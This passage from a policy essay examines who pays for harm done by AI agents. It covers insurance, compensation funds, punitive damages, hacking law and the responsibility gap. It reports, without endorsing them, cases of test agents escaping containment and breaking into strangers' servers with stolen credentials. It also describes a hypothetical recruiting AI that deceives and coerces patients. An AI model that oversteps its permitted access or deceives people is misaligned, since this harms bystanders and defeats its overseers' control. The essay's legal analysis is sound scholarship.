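Opponents of broad liability worry that it will discourage useful products. Some lawmakers would offer developers immunity in return for openness. PYMNTS describes a bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis that would protect developers from claims over the use of their products by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers publish key information about their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of exchange the "carrot"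 because immunity encourages companies to be open about their practices. The exchange makes more sense for software used by a doctor, who can check its output before acting on it, than for an agent that affects strangers without anyone checking.

Research on other industries gives some support to the objection that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers and found that moderate liability costs went together with more research on new products, perhaps because companies were trying to make them safer, while very high costs went together with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits in the early 1990s frightened off the companies that supplied plastics for them, although the suppliers' own inventions did not decline. Developers of openly released models could react in the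 same way if they were liable for whatever strangers built with them. This is a good reason to place liability on those who control the risk and to be careful with very large punitive awards, but not to excuse a laboratory whose own system escapes during a test.

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, argues that a developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure without being able to predict every output, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* reports. He is replying to the other common objection to liability, that making a company pay for harm nobody can foresee is unfair and useless because nobody can take precautions against it. Hilbert says people make choices at every stage of an AI system's life. They set its goal, train it, decide where it will work and with what permissions, give it instructions and monitor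 it afterwards. Similarly, courts in negligence cases generally consider whether a company could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact events that led to it. OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents looking for weaknesses in software might attack someone outside the test, not that they would choose Hugging Face.

Some accidents will still be unforeseeable, and negligence law leaves their victims without compensation. Strict liability covers them. A developer that knows it will have to pay for unforeseeable accidents also has a reason to look for unknown dangers in advance, start with smaller tests, and cancel a run whose benefits are slight. Somebody has to bear the loss, and without strict liability it falls on a bystander who knew even less than the developer and gained nothing from the test. That is a reason to hold even a careful company liable for a danger it could not have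 known about, though doing so may seem harsh.

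## Insurance, compensation funds and a payer named in advance

Even under strict liability, a victim collects compensation only if the company that caused the harm can pay. A start-up with a rented server could run an agent that does millions of dollars of damage, and the start-up's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. A government can require such companies to carry insurance, or decide before any accident who will pay the victims.

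### Companies that cannot pay in full

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company takes too little care because it can lose no more than its assets and so ignores any damages above that amount.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose accidents each do 100 of harm, has assets of only 20. If it spends nothing on care, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, an expected cost of 2. Spending 2 on care reduces the chance to 4 per cent but raises the total expected cost to 2.8, and spending 5 raises that total to 5.6. The developer therefore spends nothing on care.

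It would not buy insurance voluntarily either, because full cover would cost it a premium of 4 even if it took proper care, and four fifths of that would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to its victims. If the law makes full insurance compulsory, the result depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

| Spending on care | Cost with assets of 20 and no insurance | Cost with full insurance priced by care | Cost with full insurance at a fixed premium of 10 |
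|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 8 | 15 |

An insurer that can observe the developer's care charges a premium of 10, 4 or 3, the expected harm at each level of care. The developer then bears the full cost of its choice and spends 2 on care. If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge everyone the same premium, so the developer gains nothing by being careful. The insurer expects this and sets the premium at 10.

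Compulsory insurance can reduce how much a developer spends on care. An uninsured developer with assets of 60 would spend 2 on care, because that cuts its total cost from 6 to 4.4. If it had to buy full cover at a fixed premium, it would stop spending on care.

Shavell expects insurers to observe precautions more easily when they involve equipment rather than behaviour. An insurer could check whether a test machine has an internet connection, or whether an agent's logs go to a separate computer. It would have had more trouble predicting that OpenAI's on-call staff would let a test continue despite a warning.

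A government could instead require companies to own enough to pay for the harm they might do before they can operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how careful a company is, because companies that meet the requirement keep their incentive to be careful. But it excludes some small companies whose work is worth the risk, and in AI it would favour the few developers that are already rich.

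Those developers can pay for an accident like the July intrusion, but the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed anyone's assets. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll could be even higher.

### What insurers will cover

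Until recently, most insurance policies did not mention AI. A business whose AI system injured someone could claim under its general liability policy because nothing in the policy excluded the claim. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they are now deciding whether to exclude such losses or charge for covering them.

In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. They come from ISO, which is owned by the data company Verisk and writes policy wording for much of the industry. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which applies to any system trained on data that can create "content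 or responses", including code. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly qualify. If a warehouse's agent drove a forklift into a visitor, a general liability policy with the broadest exclusion might not pay for the injury.

Insurers usually need permission from state regulators to use new policy wording. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. It cites a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of these requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. These approvals don't show how many policies contain the exclusions, and in July Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it. He defended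 exclusions by saying that without them underwriters might refuse to insure a business at all.

Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from any use or development of AI, and even from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from an AI system.

Cyber insurers have been more willing to keep paying. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published in August, found that most were clarifying how their existing policies applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. Cases without a break-in are harder. If a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent uses one of those flaws to reach and expose private data, the company has suffered a loss without a hacker, and perhaps without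 any unauthorised access at the outset. Cyber policies usually pay only after a specific security event, so the insurer could dispute the claim.

A victim in Hugging Face's position has a better chance of an insurance payout. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm that represents policyholders, notes that typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. But many now exclude state-sponsored attacks, so a victim that wrongly blamed a foreign government for an accident could give its insurer a reason not to pay.

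The agent's operator is in a weaker position. Its cyber policy may not cover damage to other people's systems, and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company. Stewarts also expects disputes over clauses that exclude intentional acts, since an agent can carry out an apparently deliberate attack that its operator never wanted. The firm argues that insurers should not treat the agent's conduct as intentional wrongdoing by the company, because intent is a human state of mind, but no court has settled the point.

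The number of accidents is also open to dispute. Suppose an agent breaks into 40 companies and causes a loss of 0.5 at each. The operator's policy pays up to 10 per event after the operator has borne the first 1. If the break-ins count as one event, the total loss is 20 and the insurer pays 10. If they count as 40 events, each loss is below 1 and the insurer pays nothing.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes one from the brokerage Founder Shield that can, for an extra charge, cover an AI system that orders too much stock, like the purchasing agent in the earlier example. The specialist insurer Armilla tests a model for weaknesses and examines the customer's risk management before offering cover, and it refuses to cover anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. These checks help an insurer see how careful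 a customer is, so they could support lower premiums for careful customers. They probably work best for a business using a finished product, because a laboratory's unreleased model may change every few weeks.

Insurers offer little cover compared with what a leading AI developer might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells this insurance and benefits if people think it is scarce, but Munich Re's limit supports his claim.

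Insurers find these risks hard to price partly because they have few past claims to learn from, though they will gradually collect more. They also worry about many customers relying on the same model, because one fault could then cause many accidents at once, and more claims data won't change that. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If a single fault would hit all the businesses at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It has to keep far more money in reserve in the second case, and it may prefer not to sell the policy.

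### Punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen

Gabriel Weil's punitive damages, which would add the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe to the bill for a smaller accident, have to be divided among that accident's victims. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive award to one victim:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is the total expected loss from all accidents for which victims could realistically collect damages. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is connected with the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would cut it by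 only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure across all the harm in CT.

Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people, and some of them become ill. Suppose a reasonable developer would have seen a 1 in 10,000 chance that this system would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, the expected loss, N, is $1 billion. If the patients lost $50 million in total and one of them lost $1 million, that patient bore 2 per cent of the losses and receives 2 per cent of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages. This assumes that the injury has an average connection with the larger danger. If the connection is a fifth of the average, the award is $4 million.

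The awards to all the victims add up to N on average, however small their ordinary losses are. A developer can therefore reduce its punitive damages only by reducing the risk of catastrophe or by preventing every injury that could lead to a lawsuit, not just a few minor ones.

A serious weakness of Weil's scheme is that a developer might train its systems to avoid small, visible accidents while leaving the larger danger in place. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his scheme could encourage this, and answers that courts should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is connected with the uninsurable risk. The largest awards would then go to the accidents that reveal the most about that risk, but this cannot help if no such accident happens. On the Institute for Law & AI's website, he concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks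 that are unlikely to produce a warning.

American law poses two further obstacles. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, as Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Legislatures could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on how far punitive damages may exceed the victim's actual loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable, and the patient in the example would receive 20 times the loss.

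Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil expects rival experts to give them different figures, and argues that errors do little harm as long as juries are not biased in one direction. But a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million would set N at $10 million, while one that put it at 1 in 100 would set it at $100 billion. Errors of this size average out over hundreds of trials, but a developer might face only one, and the higher figure could bankrupt it.

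The court would also need to know the threshold above which harm is uninsurable. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover no more than around $10 billion, although his paper had assumed a threshold of $1 trillion. He would set the threshold low at first and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover. If Lewin-Smith's account of the AI market is right, the threshold would have to start below $10 billion.

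A company that cannot pay a judgment can ignore punitive damages as easily as ordinary ones. Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Unless those states changed their law, the insurance would cover only the victims' ordinary losses, and the company would be unable to pay the punitive damages, which would be the largest part of the bill.

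### Nuclear plants

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident, and manufacturers were reluctant to supply reactors if one faulty part could bankrupt them. International treaties signed in 1960 and 1963 placed all liability on the plant's operator, even if only a supplier was at fault. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and suppliers do not each need to insure against the same accident.

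The United States reached a similar result through the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Victims can still sue a supplier, but insurance bought by the operator pays on behalf of whoever is liable. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 per cent surcharge if necessary. There are roughly 95 reactors, so the two layers provide about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims if the damage exceeds it. Congress renewed the law in 2024 for another 40 years.

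Insurers paid about $71 million for the largest claim so far, which followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The shared second layer has never paid anything, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The shared layer gives every reactor owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, since an accident anywhere could cost it $158 million per reactor. A few large AI developers might monitor each other for the same reason. The cap on liability weakens the incentive to take care, because it makes a rich company behave as if it were judgment-proof. In the care example, a developer whose liability was capped at 20 would spend nothing on care, however large its assets. With a cap of 40, it would spend 2. A cap is therefore safe only if it is high enough to make proper care worthwhile.

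In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, CSIS, a research organisation in Washington, recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme of this kind for AI catastrophes that would hit many insured companies at once. It also recommends that governments license independent bodies to check developers' safety practices, which would let insurers base premiums on those practices. The checks should come first, because if the government promised to pay for disasters before anyone could measure how careful developers were, the largest developers would get free insurance and have less reason to avoid a disaster.

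It is also easier to name the payer for a nuclear plant than for an AI agent. A plant has one licensed operator and a fixed address, whereas an agent may combine one company's model with another's software and run on a third company's account. The law could name the developer as the payer for a laboratory's own tests. For an agent sold to the public, it could require one of the companies involved to register as the payer before the sale, and let that company recover money from the others after it pays.

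### Self-driving cars

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured and pay for most damaged property. Victims do not need to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Insurers have lawyers and engineers and handle many similar accidents, so they can dispute a software fault with a manufacturer more easily than an injured pedestrian could.

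The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company responsible for how the car drives. This company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must register as the car's authorised self-driving entity before the car can qualify as self-driving. It must ensure the car continues to meet the legal safety standard, and the government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation if it does not. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government planned to bring the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience with it yet.

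A similar rule for AI agents would have helped RubyGems. It could have claimed from an insurer without first finding out which company's agents had flooded its registry and proving carelessness, and left the rest to the insurer's lawyers. But the British system relies on number plates, so an agent would need an equivalent, such as a signed credential that names its insurer. The victim could then claim without learning who the operator was, which would also protect the privacy of ordinary users. The law would also have to cover financial loss, because the British rule covers only injury and property damage, and most of the accidents of 2026 caused neither.

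### Funds for victims of an unknown operator

Neither compulsory insurance nor a named payer helps when nobody can trace an agent to an operator or an insurer. Victims of hit-and-run drivers face the same problem. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers must finance, compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Shavell mentions similar American funds, such as one in New Jersey to which car insurers contributed.

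The Bureau is stricter about property damage. If nobody can identify the other vehicle, it generally pays for property only when somebody was also seriously hurt. Otherwise, a driver who hit a wall could blame an invented car and claim for the damage. An AI fund would attract similar fraud, since a company that deleted its own files could blame an unidentified agent. The fund could reduce this risk by asking for records from someone other than the claimant, such as a cloud provider, and by making victims bear the first part of every loss.

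The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds are another model. They pay when a tanker's owner cannot pay in full or when nobody can identify the tanker. If the tanker is unidentified, claimants only have to show that the oil came from a ship. In 2021, the Funds agreed to compensate victims in Israel after tar from an unidentified source washed up along the coast.

An AI fund could similarly require victims to show that an AI agent caused the harm, but not whose agent it was. It should not require proof that the harm was an accident. Victims who have only their own logs usually cannot tell overreach from misuse or hijacking, so a fund limited to accidents would reject most of those it was meant to help. Covering attacks as well would cost more, but the fund could cap each payment.

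*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposed AI guarantee schemes modelled on the funds that protect bank customers when a bank fails. The schemes would pay victims when a lawsuit was hopeless because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when suing would be too complicated and expensive. The AI industry would fund them in advance, with a separate scheme for each sector, such as health care or finance. Membership would be compulsory, since otherwise the riskiest companies would be the keenest to join. Victims who accepted a payment would give up their right to sue.

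The proposal draws on Tracy Pearl's plan for an American fund for people hurt by self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers of the cars would pay for it through a sales tax, and manufacturers that took part would have to share data and help improve designs. One of Pearl's models was the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which paid victims of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill without making them go to court. The facility is a good precedent for paying quickly, but it does little to show who should pay when the operator is unknown, because everyone knew which company had to finance it.

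Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought in 2020 that a single crisis was highly unlikely to empty an AI fund. That is less plausible now, because insurers' main fears include one widely used model failing everywhere at once. A fund would therefore need a limit on its total payments, and probably a right to collect more from its members after a large accident, as the American nuclear scheme has.

A victim who has been paid in full can reasonably give up the right to sue, but the fund should take over that right. If a fund had compensated RubyGems in May, it could have demanded the money back from OpenAI in September, when researchers traced the packages. A fund would also handle many cases, so it could afford better investigators than a single victim could and might notice the same agent in several cases. If the fund couldn't sue, operators would gain from being hard to trace, because the rest of the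 industry would pay for the harm they did.

### Levies that reward care

The simplest levy charges every company the same amount, or the same percentage of its revenue, which can remove the incentive to take care. If ten developers share every loss equally, an accident that does 100 of harm costs the developer responsible only 10, and in the care example a developer that expects to pay 10 spends nothing on precautions. The oil funds have this weakness. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay according to the tonnage, so a refinery pays the same per tonne whether it hires well-maintained tankers or rusty ones.

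Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer levies based on risk. If the fund charged the developer 10 for taking no care, 4 for spending 2 on care and 3 for spending 5, it would restore the incentive to spend 2, as insurance priced by care does. But car insurers learn much about a driver's risk from past accidents, and this fund couldn't judge companies that way because it would pay for accidents that nobody could connect with a company. It would have to base its charges on things an auditor can check beforehand, such as technical limits, monitoring and how long a company keeps its logs.

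The fund could also charge less for agents that are easy to trace, because their victims can claim from the operator or its insurer instead. Suppose two operators each have ten equally harmful accidents a year, and investigators can trace nine of the first operator's but only five of the second's. The first operator leaves one accident for the fund to cover and the second leaves five, so the second should pay five times as much. The fund could estimate these shares through drills, in which an auditor has each operator's agents send harmless requests to a test website, and investigators try to work out where the requests came from.

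Some of the most dangerous operators would pay nothing into the fund, because a person who runs a freely downloaded model on a private computer, perhaps in another country, is unlikely to register for a levy. The fund could collect from companies that rent out computing power, which are easier to find, but many of their customers have nothing to do with AI agents and would pay for other people's accidents. This could still compensate victims, though it would do little to make an untraceable operator more careful, because that operator would pay the same whether or not its agents caused accidents.

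## Criminal law and the missing intention

A criminal court can send people to prison, which an executive may fear even if the company can easily afford a fine or is too poor to pay one. But most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and in an accident nobody intended the harm. Governments that threaten retaliation face the same obstacle.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state laws, distinguishes four culpable mental states. Suppose an operator's agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The operator acted purposely if it wanted the break-in, and knowingly if it was practically certain that a break-in would happen. It was reckless if it knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ran the agent anyway, and negligent if it should have known of that risk but did not. The Code also requires recklessness and negligence to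 be gross departures from proper conduct, so criminal negligence is worse than the ordinary carelessness a victim must prove in a civil suit.

If a law punishes only purposeful or knowing hacking, a careless developer has nothing to fear from it, however long the sentence.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. One of its broadest offences is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Applied to OpenAI's part in the July intrusion, the elements look like this:

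| Element | The July intrusion | Could a prosecutor prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person | OpenAI is a company, and the law counts companies as persons | Yes |
| who accesses a computer | The agents entered Hugging Face's servers; a court would have to treat this as access by OpenAI | Uncertain |
| intentionally | Nobody at OpenAI ordered the break-in or knew about it at the time | Probably not |
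| without authorisation | The agents used other people's credentials | Yes |
| where the computer is protected | This covers almost any computer connected to the internet | Yes |
| and obtains information | The agents downloaded four private code repositories | Yes |

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks a criminal case would fail on intention. *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes him as saying that even if an agent intended something, that intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

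Another part of the CFAA mentions recklessness, and Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that prosecutors could use it against a company that tests hacking agents with their safeguards off and some internet connection. But under this offence, the defendant must intentionally access a computer without authorisation and then recklessly cause damage. Recklessness is enough only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI meant to enter somebody else's computer.

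The precedents that Mondaq cites have the same limitation, because the defendants intended the act that caused the harm, whereas OpenAI had meant its agents to stay off the internet. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of machines. He had not meant to crash them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed against the carmaker, which had deliberately sent a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

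The answer would change if somebody at the company found out and left the agents running inside a stranger's network to get the results, because the company would then arguably have chosen the access from that point on. Courts also sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, if the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's on-call staff saw suspicious activity in June and advised that nobody needed to stop the test. That looks more like misjudging a warning than avoiding the truth, although internal messages could show otherwise.

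Victims can also sue under the CFAA if they have lost at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright notes, but they have to prove a violation, including the required state of mind. The Act rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A victim of carelessness therefore has to rely on ordinary negligence law.

### The ruling on Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the closest an American appeals court has come to deciding who is responsible for an agent's access. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025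 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the injunction. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on the route the data took. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to prosecution, and applied the rule of lenity, under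 which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A judge has since dismissed parts of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

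The ruling does not settle what happens when an agent breaks in uninstructed. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. They also stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). Someone who asks the Assistant to find shoes on Amazon intends it to visit Amazon, but in July no user had asked for anything from Hugging Face.

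The reasoning could help a prosecutor. If an agent is only a tool, its user is the one who gains access, and in July the user was OpenAI. That might settle the uncertain element in the table, but the intention would still be missing. The ruling could help LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI in the same way, because the Ninth Circuit read California's computer crime law as covering a person who causes access as well as one who gains it.

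Developers cannot count on the ruling either. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's piece, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. He thinks that past some threshold, which nobody has yet defined, a court will decide that the provider is the one acting.

### What American officials said

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order did not change what counts as illegal. In September, after several companies had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations, FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish people who had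 built something lawfully if a criminal then altered it.

Patel described a criminal developer and a criminal who misuses somebody else's model. Neither description fits a laboratory whose agent escapes during a test, so his approach would not cover accidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that the department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

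The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation when that article appeared in late September. The three lawsuits against OpenAI described earlier are all civil cases.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would change the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

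The rule for operators leaves some doubt about whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless. If it is the agent, a court would have to find a state of mind in a machine. Hawley seems to mean the operator, since he wrote in a Washington Post article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

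Developers would face a stricter test than operators. "Had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence standards, so a developer might commit a crime without noticing any danger. In the July case, OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked. The dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable, and a prosecutor could use the same evidence as a victim suing for negligence.

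Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Hawley has promised higher criminal penalties, but neither senator gives a maximum sentence in his statement. The CFAA already allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of intentionally entering a computer and recklessly causing serious damage. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. Private victims could presumably use the CFAA's existing civil claim if the new offences count as violations of that Act.

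The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the false murder tip in Philadelphia or to an agent that injured someone with a forklift.

The bill has made little visible progress. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the legislation, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they had introduced it. It had not passed when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article that opposes the bill, argues that it came too late in the current Congress to advance. That Congress ends in early January 2027, when any bill that has not passed lapses.

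### Punishing recklessness and failure to supervise

Hawley predicts that companies would take more care in how they train agents if they were held responsible for the results. The same argument supports civil liability, but the threat of prison can influence people whom damages cannot. The directors of a start-up with too little money to pay damages would still fear prison, and they could not insure themselves against a sentence or pass it on to shareholders.

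The threat of punishment can also deter recklessness. A manager who understands that an agent may be attacking strangers, and lets the test finish anyway, is weighing a known risk against a benefit. The prospect of prison changes that calculation, which it cannot do for someone who never saw the danger.

RedState objects that heavy liability would slow American developers in their competition with China, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works when someone misuses an AI system, but in an accident no one plays the robber's part. If the developer is not responsible for the agent's conduct then, it is hard to say who is.

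A more serious objection is that recklessness depends on what a company knew. A developer that tests little can truthfully say it was unaware of a risk, whereas thorough testing would have left it with a file of warnings. Mondaq advises companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a record of careful analysis can help to defeat a charge of recklessness. But prosecutors could use the same record to convict a company that ignored its analysis, which gives executives a reason not to commission one. The senators' "reason to know" standard partly solves this, since deliberate ignorance would be no defence, but it could also send people to prison for a mistake.

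Criminal investigations can also make it harder to learn from an accident. Engineers who might face charges have a right to stay silent, and their lawyers will usually tell them to use it. American aviation's reporting system does not protect reports of crimes, so such a system can protect fewer honest reports as more kinds of carelessness count as crimes.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail. Operators often could not comply with a law that made it a crime not to watch every step. The law could instead require working alarms, a tested way to shut agents down, and a prompt response to alarms, all of which an executive can arrange.

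There is a precedent for punishing executives in this way. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rat-contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Park had not intended the contamination and had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to correct the problem and failed to do so after inspectors warned the company. He was fined $250. Courts have more readily accepted offences that require no guilty state of mind when the penalties are small, which is a reason to reserve long sentences for people who knew about the danger.

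Prosecutors may also charge the person nearest the accident rather than the people who designed the system. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for failing to oversee its drivers. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If AI companies can name a junior employee as each agent's supervisor, a law against poor supervision could likewise lead to charges against that employee rather than the company.

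Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that criminal law has a place but that the need to prove intent may limit it, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He recommended strict civil liability for developers instead. Two weeks later, speakers at a congressional panel warned against presuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful, according to Keith's *Panel* (2026). This seems right for most accidents. More accidents call for compensating victims than for imprisoning anyone, and criminal charges suit the few cases in which somebody knew of a serious danger and ignored it, or lied about it afterwards.

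### The responsibility gap

Changing the required state of mind helps only if some human being was at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there would sometimes be nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
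2. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and an autonomous system is meant to make choices its programmers cannot predict. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control what it attacked. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow holds that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons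 is wrong.

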